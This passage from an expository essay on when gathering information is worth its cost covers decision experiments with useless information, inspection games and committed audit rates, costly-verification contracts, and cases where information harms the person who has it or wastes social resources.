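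It is a mistake to treat *B* as if it were *V*. A scan ordered to reassure a patient may be worthwhile, but the doctor should compare it with other ways of reassuring them, such as a longer conversation. One way to tell *B* and *V* apart is to ask whether you would still pay for the result if it arrived after you had acted. If you would, you value knowing. If not, you should be able to name a result that would change your action, or admit that you want to feel more confident when you choose.

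### Experiments with useless information

Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, asked people about a patient who had an 80% chance of having globoma, an invented disease, and otherwise had either popitis or flapemia. Each disease had its own treatment, which did nothing for the other two. A scan would always be positive for popitis and always negative for flapemia, but for globoma it was equally likely to be positive or negative.

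Many participants wanted the scan, even though it could not affect the choice of treatment. Out of 100 such patients, 80 have globoma, and 40 of those 80 test positive. Even if the other 20 all had popitis, globoma would still be twice as likely as popitis after a positive result. If the other two diseases are equally likely, the scan leaves the chance of globoma at 80% and only rules out one of them. This lowers the entropy from 0.92 to 0.72 bits, so a rule that rewarded information would favour the scan.

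Some participants may have imagined a use for the scan, such as showing which treatment to try next if the one for globoma failed. The problem doesn't mention a second treatment, but real doctors often have one.

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and were offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, decline it, or pay a nonrefundable $5 fee to keep the offer open for two days. One group imagined that they had passed and another that they had failed. A third group imagined that they did not yet know the result but would learn it before the extended offer ended.

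| Exam result | Buy | Don't buy | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students would buy the holiday after either result, yet most of those who didn't know the result paid to wait for it. The table alone doesn't prove that they wasted money, because some students might buy only after passing and others only after failing. But when Tversky and Shafir asked another group about both cases, about two thirds gave the same answer to each. So at most about a third could have used the result, far fewer than the 61% who paid. Still, the decisions were imaginary, and some students may have wanted the extra time for other reasons.

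Eliaz and Schotter (2010) object in *Paying For Confidence* that participants in earlier experiments may not have realized the information was useless, for example because they did not update by Bayes' rule. In their own experiments, participants could pay to learn how likely their preferred choice was to be right, even though the answer would not change that choice. Suppose, for instance, that a prize is in box A with a probability of either 90% or 60%, and otherwise in box B. You should choose A in both cases, so learning which case applies has no decision value.

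People paid anyway, which Eliaz and Schotter attribute to a desire to feel confident when choosing. Further versions of the experiment made general curiosity and faulty updating less likely explanations. If they are right, the participants were buying a feeling, which is a legitimate payoff. Paying for confidence could still be an expensive habit in medicine, and Eliaz and Schotter quote a 1995 article's reminder to doctors that "not every diagnosis must be nailed down with the final test".

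Buying useless information wastes money, and it does further harm if people then act on the information. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, asked participants to decide on a mortgage application from a recent graduate with a good job and an unpaid debt. One group knew from the start that the debt was $5,000, and 71% of them rejected the application. A second group knew only that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000, and could wait to find out which. Most waited and learned that it was $5,000. Only 21% of those who waited then rejected the application, although they had the same facts as the first group.

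Anyone who would reject an applicant over a $5,000 debt would presumably also do so over a larger one, so for most participants the answer should have had no value. If people inclined to approve were more likely to wait, that could explain at most part of the difference. About 29% would have approved if they had been given the facts at the start. Since more than half of participants waited, these people could make up at most 58% of those who waited, but 79% of that group approved.

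Bastardi and Shafir suggest that people who seek out a piece of information then use it to decide. In the mortgage example, the lower figure may have seemed like good news only because participants had been waiting to hear whether the debt was larger. Lenders who know they react this way have the same reason as Ann to decline the answer, or to decide before asking how they would respond to a $5,000 debt.

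## Checking people who respond to being checked

A taxpayer or supplier may decide whether to cheat based on how likely they think an inspection is, whereas a shipment is sound or faulty whether or not the buyer inspects it. A rule for when to inspect can therefore go badly wrong if it treats the chance of cheating as fixed, because that chance depends partly on the rule.

### An inspection game

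Suppose an inspector handles many cases, each involving a different person who can comply or cheat. A person who cheats gains 10 if the inspector doesn't check their case and loses 40 if the inspector does. An inspection costs 5 and always catches cheating in time to prevent a loss of 100.

| | Person complies | Person cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Inspector −5, person 0 | Inspector −5, person −40 |
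| Don't inspect | Inspector 0, person 0 | Inspector −100, person +10 |

Under a value gate, the inspector checks a case when the chance of cheating is above 5%, because the expected loss then exceeds the fee. Suppose the inspector estimates this chance from last year's cheating rate, and people can predict what the inspector will do. After a year without cheating, the inspector checks no cases, so everyone cheats, at a loss of 100 per case. The next year the inspector checks every case, so nobody cheats, and the only loss is the fee of 5 per case. The average loss over the two years is 52.50 per case, more than ten times the cost of inspecting every case every year.

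Neither side can afford to be predictable. In a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, both choose at random. If the inspector checks with probability *y*, cheating has an expected payoff of

$$10(1-y) - 40y = 10 - 50y,$$

which is zero at *y* = 0.2. If people cheat with probability *x*, leaving a case unchecked loses 100*x* on average, which equals the fee at *x* = 0.05. The inspector therefore checks 20% of cases, people cheat in 5% of them, and the inspector loses 5 per case on average. That is the same as the cost of inspecting every case, so being free to skip inspections gains the inspector nothing.

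In equilibrium, the cheating rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. If the loss from being caught rises from 40 to 90, the inspector checks half as often and people cheat just as much as before. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, call this the central paradox of law enforcement. They credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with naming the underlying mistake, treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fact of nature like the weather, the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

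Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that penalties matter when the numbers of people and inspectors are finite. In their simulations, people copy others who are doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium. Cheating and inspection rise and fall in cycles until chance eliminates one of the options. Cheating usually disappears when penalties are either very high or barely larger than the gain from cheating. The risk that everyone ends up cheating is highest when penalties are moderate. But in this model, nobody can start cheating again once the last cheat has stopped, because there is no one left to copy. Real people can think of cheating for themselves, so the result is weak evidence that high penalties would eliminate it permanently.

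### Committing to an inspection rate

The inspector can do much better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. If people know that the inspector will check 21% of cases at random, cheating has an expected payoff of −0.50, so nobody who cares only about these payoffs will cheat. The inspector then loses 1.05 per case.

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) analysed this kind of announcement. It assumed that the inspector can announce a random strategy in advance, while the other player, who has promised to comply, cannot openly threaten to break that promise. The idea came out of work on arms control. According to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), the study of such games began in that field in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the inspector as using a "roulette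 wheel" whose odds the other side can verify.

The next table shows how the inspector's average loss changes with the payoffs. The last column assumes the inspector commits to checking at a rate just high enough to deter cheating.

| Payoffs | Inspection rate | Cheating without commitment | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 5% | 5 | 1 |
| Being caught costs 90 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.50 |
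| Unchecked cheating gains 40 | 50% | 5% | 5 | 2.50 |
| Inspection costs 1 | 20% | 1% | 1 | 0.20 |

Higher penalties do help an inspector who can commit, because a lower inspection rate is then enough.

With the committed rate, every inspection finds nothing and leads to no action the inspector would not have taken anyway. Judged one at a time, each is worth 0 and costs 5, so a value gate would reject them all. An uncertainty trigger would also reject them, because there is no uncertainty about whether people are cheating. The inspections are worthwhile because people expect them, so the inspector has to value the whole policy. If *ℓ*(*y*) is the average loss from undetected cheating when people know that the inspection rate is *y*, and *c* is the cost of an inspection, the policy is worth

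$$\ell(0) - \ell(y) - c\,y$$

At a checking rate of 21%, nobody cheats and the policy is worth 100 − 0 − 1.05 = 98.95 per case. At 19%, everyone cheats and the inspector catches only 19% of them, so the policy is worth 100 − 81 − 0.95 = 18.05. The drop is sudden because everyone in the example has the same payoffs. In practice, some people would be easier to deter than others, so the loss would change more gradually.

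Many people would also comply without any inspections. Suppose only 3% would ever cheat. That is below the gate's 5% cutoff, so an inspector following the gate would inspect no one and lose 3 per case. Committing to inspect about 20% of cases would deter cheating and cost only 1 per case. In this example, deterrence therefore justifies inspections only when more than about 1% of people would otherwise cheat.

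Deterrence also makes past results misleading. Someone who judged the committed policy by how much cheating its inspections found would conclude that it was a waste and cancel it. Inspecting a random sample is a good way to learn what checks are worth when the facts are fixed, but here it would have the same problem. It would be better to announce different inspection rates to different groups and compare how much each group cheats.

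#### Mistakes and limited budgets

Inaccurate inspections make deterrence more expensive. If inspections detect only 70% of cheating, the inspector has to check about 29% of cases instead of 20%. If 30% of the compliant people inspected are also wrongly accused, and each person wrongly accused loses 40, complying becomes less attractive and the required rate rises to about 43%. Inspections would cost the inspector about 2.20 per case, and people who comply would lose an average of about 5.20 each to false accusations.

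A fixed inspection budget is a problem if the people being inspected can see how much of it is left. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods. If the inspector commits to random inspections, the other side complies while any inspections remain and breaks the rules once they run out. For example, take three periods, one inspection, and an opponent who wants to commit a single violation. An undetected violation gives the opponent a payoff of 1 and the inspector a payoff of −1, while a detected one ends the game with no gain for the opponent. The inspector should be equally likely to inspect in each period. The opponent waits for the inspection, then commits the violation in the next period if there is one, so it succeeds two times in three.

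Commitment still helps a little here. If a detected violation is a loss of 0.5 for the inspector, the inspector's average loss is 0.67 with commitment and 0.80 without it. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could use a public randomizing device and specify an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, so no one could wait for the inspections to run out.

### The temptation to skip the check

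The inspector has a reason to break the commitment to inspect. Once people believe the announcement and comply, skipping an inspection saves 5 and loses nothing. But if people expect the inspector to skip inspections, they will cheat.

The same difficulty affects contracts. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that knows the return on its project and an investor who can learn it only through a costly audit. They agree in advance on what the firm will pay and when the investor will audit. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the return, because the firm would always report whichever return led to the lowest payment. Townsend shows that, under certain assumptions, the best contract without random audits has the firm pay a fixed amount when its return is high and has the investor audit when the return is below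 a cutoff. This resembles ordinary debt, with the audit as bankruptcy, and also an insurance policy with a deductible, where the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim for.

For example, suppose a project is equally likely to return 20 or 100, an audit costs the firm 5, and the investor needs an average payment of 40. The firm can promise to pay 65 unless it reports a return of 20, in which case it must go through an audit and hand over the remaining 15. A firm that made 100 gains nothing by reporting 20, because the audit would expose it. Every report of 20 is therefore true, and the investor learns nothing new from the audit. Once the firm has reported 20, both sides would be better off skipping the audit and sharing the 5. But if the firm could count on the audit being skipped, it would report 20 every time.

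Random audits can reduce the waste. Suppose the investor audits only some of the firms that report 20, takes 15 from those telling the truth, and takes everything from those caught lying. A firm that made 100 keeps 35 if it tells the truth. If it lies, it keeps 85 when there is no audit and nothing when there is. If the firm is indifferent to risk, auditing about 59% of low reports is enough to keep it honest, so the investor can skip the other 41%. A firm that fears losing everything would need even fewer audits. Townsend proves that random audits can be better than certain ones for both sides, and admits that this weakens his main results. He gives bank audits and tax audits as examples of checks that are partly random. The investor must still commit to carrying out the chosen share of audits, but this costs less than auditing every low report.

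In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) works out the best contract when the party paying for the work cannot commit to an audit. The contract then has to give that party a reason to audit and the other party a reason to comply. Some noncompliance has to remain, or the paying party would have no reason to audit. Khalil also finds that audits are more likely without commitment than with it. In the inspection game, the audit rate is about 20% either way because the payoffs are fixed, whereas Khalil lets the parties design the contract to account for the lack of commitment.

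Having someone else do the checking can make a commitment credible. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can do as well as if it could fully commit to a tax audit policy by delegating the audits to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. If the government keeps control and commits to those same totals directly, it cannot do as well. In the inspection game, a manager paid to maintain the 21% rate would have no reason to stop when the inspections found nothing, but a manager paid for each cheat caught would have a reason to.

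Another approach is to let people request a check. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* studies an organization that sets limits for someone who is better informed but prefers to go too far, such as a department that always wants a bigger budget. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the department spend freely up to a limit, or request an audit and receive the right amount if the limit is much too low. If audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only intermediate requests, so a rule of auditing every request above some size may be wrong.

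Commitment is less useful when the other side has already acted. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers offenders who break a rule openly before the authority decides how to respond. The authority can't change what they did, much as the buyer can't change what is already in a shipment, but its response may still influence later offenders.

### When other people know what you know

Information can also hurt someone who uses it perfectly, because others change their behaviour when they learn that the person has it. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 80 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 and 20. If neither person knows which it is, the car is worth 40 on average to the owner and 60 to the buyer. If they always agree on a price halfway between their values, they trade at 50 and each gains 10.

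Now suppose the buyer knows that the owner has had the car inspected but can't see the result. An owner with a good car won't sell for less than 80, but a buyer won't pay 80 for a car worth 60 on average. So only bad cars sell, and they sell for 10.

| Who knows the car's quality | Owner's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Owner, and the buyer is aware of this | 5 | 5 |
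| Owner, in secret | 25 | −15 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A free inspection is worth −5 to the owner if the buyer hears about it, and +15 if the owner can keep it secret and sell only bad cars at the old price of 50. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the owner can't just ignore the result. The owner could promise to sell the car whatever the inspection found, but the buyer would have no reason to believe that promise. The owner can avoid the loss by showing the buyer the result.

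Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, give examples in which information helps every player, only the one who receives it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody. They find that, under some conditions, these reversals disappear in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) mentions games in which the first player to move has an advantage and the second is worse off for seeing that move. For example, suppose two owners each want to open a shop in a town that can support only one. If the second owner is sure to see whether the first has opened, the first can open and count on the second to stay away.

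Information is safer when people want the same thing. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues identify a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. In these games, one combination of payoffs is best for every player, so no one has a reason to exploit what others know. Members of a surgical team who all want the patient to recover are roughly in this position.

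A value gate can handle such cases if the chooser predicts how others will respond with and without the check. The car's owner should compare 10 with 5, not just ask whether knowing the quality would improve the decision at a fixed price.

### Private gains and social waste

A check can be worthwhile for the person who makes it but worth nothing to everyone together. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, gives an example in which everyone has 100 units of corn this year. Next year each person will have 200 units if conditions are good (probability 0.6) or 80 if they are bad. People can trade corn now for the right to receive corn next year if conditions are good, or for the right to receive it if they are bad.

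Suppose one person secretly learns that conditions will be good. They can sell the right to 80 units in bad conditions, which will turn out to be worthless, and use the proceeds to buy 133 more units in good conditions. If everyone learns it, prices change at once and everyone keeps the corn they already had. The table shows expected utility before anyone knows what the news will be, and also gives the gain as an equivalent increase in next year's corn.

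| Who learns next year's conditions | Expected utility | As good as multiplying next year's corn by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.54 | 1 |
| Everyone | 9.54 | 1 |
| One person, who adjusts their own holdings | 10.21 | 1.96 |
| One person, who also speculates on prices | 10.88 | 3.84 |

The informed person gains only what others lose, because the information produces no extra corn. Society wastes the resources spent on getting it, even though each person's gate would correctly lead them to spend those resources.

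Public information can even do harm if it arrives before people trade. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry, another has the opposite prospects, and wet and dry years are equally likely. They can agree to split the harvest equally, so each is sure of 50. If they hear a perfect forecast first, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Hirshleifer concludes that people who dislike risk would pay to prevent such a forecast from coming out before they trade.

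Information is socially useful when it changes what people produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can also give up one unit of corn now to plant either a crop that yields 25 more units in good conditions or one that yields 24 more in bad conditions. At the original prices, the crop for bad conditions is the better investment. If everyone learns that conditions will be good, they switch to the other crop and the harvest rises. But someone who learns this secretly should still plant the crop for bad conditions, knowing that it will fail, and sell the rights to it before anyone else finds out.

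Disagreement can lead people to overspend on public information too. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and has a social value of only $5, from identifying the faster horse. An owner who is sure of winning might expect to make $90 from bets, which isn't enough to pay for the race. Two such owners could split the cost and both expect a profit, although at least one must be wrong. The usual view was that people do too little research because others benefit from it for free. Hirshleifer shows that there is also a pressure to do too much, but not that the usual view is wrong.

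### Two separate reasons to check

In Cheredina and Lukyanov's model, where people judge a claim in turn, the reward for finding the first proof can also make checking pay at beliefs far from the action threshold. Let *x* be the probability that someone gives the claim, *p* the chance that an investigation finds proof if the claim is true, *V* the reward and *c* the cost. The net gain from investigating is

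$$x\,p\,V + D(x) - c$$

Here *D*(*x*) is the value of information, measured as the increase in the chance of acting correctly. It peaks at the action threshold of 0.5 and falls to zero at 1/(2 − *p*). Above that point, even a failed investigation would not change the person's action. The expected reward, *xpV*, keeps rising as the claim becomes more likely.

In one of their examples, *p* is 0.5, the reward is worth twice as much as acting correctly, and an investigation costs 0.7.

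| Probability that the claim is true | Value of information | Expected reward | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 65% | 0.025 | 0.65 | −0.025 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

People should investigate if they think the probability is between 47% and 60% or above 70%, but not if they think it is between 60% and 70%. No single cutoff or range works here, unlike in the shipment example, where inspecting was worthwhile for the buyer in only one range of beliefs. Uncertainty can't be the trigger either, because someone at 65% is less sure than someone at 80% but has less reason to investigate. A gate that adds the expected reward to the value of information gives the right decision for each person.

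The two ranges appear only at certain costs. In this example, they merge if an investigation costs less than about 0.67, and the lower one disappears at 0.75. Cheredina and Lukyanov show that the gap can remain even with a small rate of false proofs, so it doesn't depend on a perfect test. It may still be uncommon in practice.

#### What other people learn from an investigation

In the model, each person also has a private hint about the claim, and everyone can see who investigates and what they find. The decision to investigate can therefore reveal the hint. Suppose hints are right 80% of the time and the public thinks the claim is 40% likely to be true. A favourable hint raises the person's own estimate to 73%, so they investigate, while an unfavourable one lowers it to 14%, so they don't. If someone investigates and finds nothing, the public can still infer that their hint was favourable.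 That hint is stronger evidence than the failed search, so the public estimate rises from 40% to 57%.

Investigations eventually stop, even if the claim is true and nobody has proved it. If the public estimate falls below about 18% in this example, even a favourable hint leaves a person's own estimate too low to justify the cost of investigating. Everyone then acts as if the claim is false, so others learn nothing from their behaviour and the public estimate stays where it is. Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that the total number of investigations is always finite if each has at least some minimum cost. When the claim is true, the average number is at most 1/*p*, which is two in this example.

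Each person who declines to investigate is making the right choice for themselves, but proof would also help everyone who came later. A larger reward would make people investigate even when they thought the claim was less likely to be true. But it could backfire if the test sometimes produces false proof and anyone with a positive result gets the reward. In the example, if false claims passed the test at least 35% of the time, the reward would cover the cost of investigating even for someone certain that the claim was false. It may be safer to make investigation free for a few people chosen at random. They would keep investigating whatever the public believed, so a true claim would eventually be proved.
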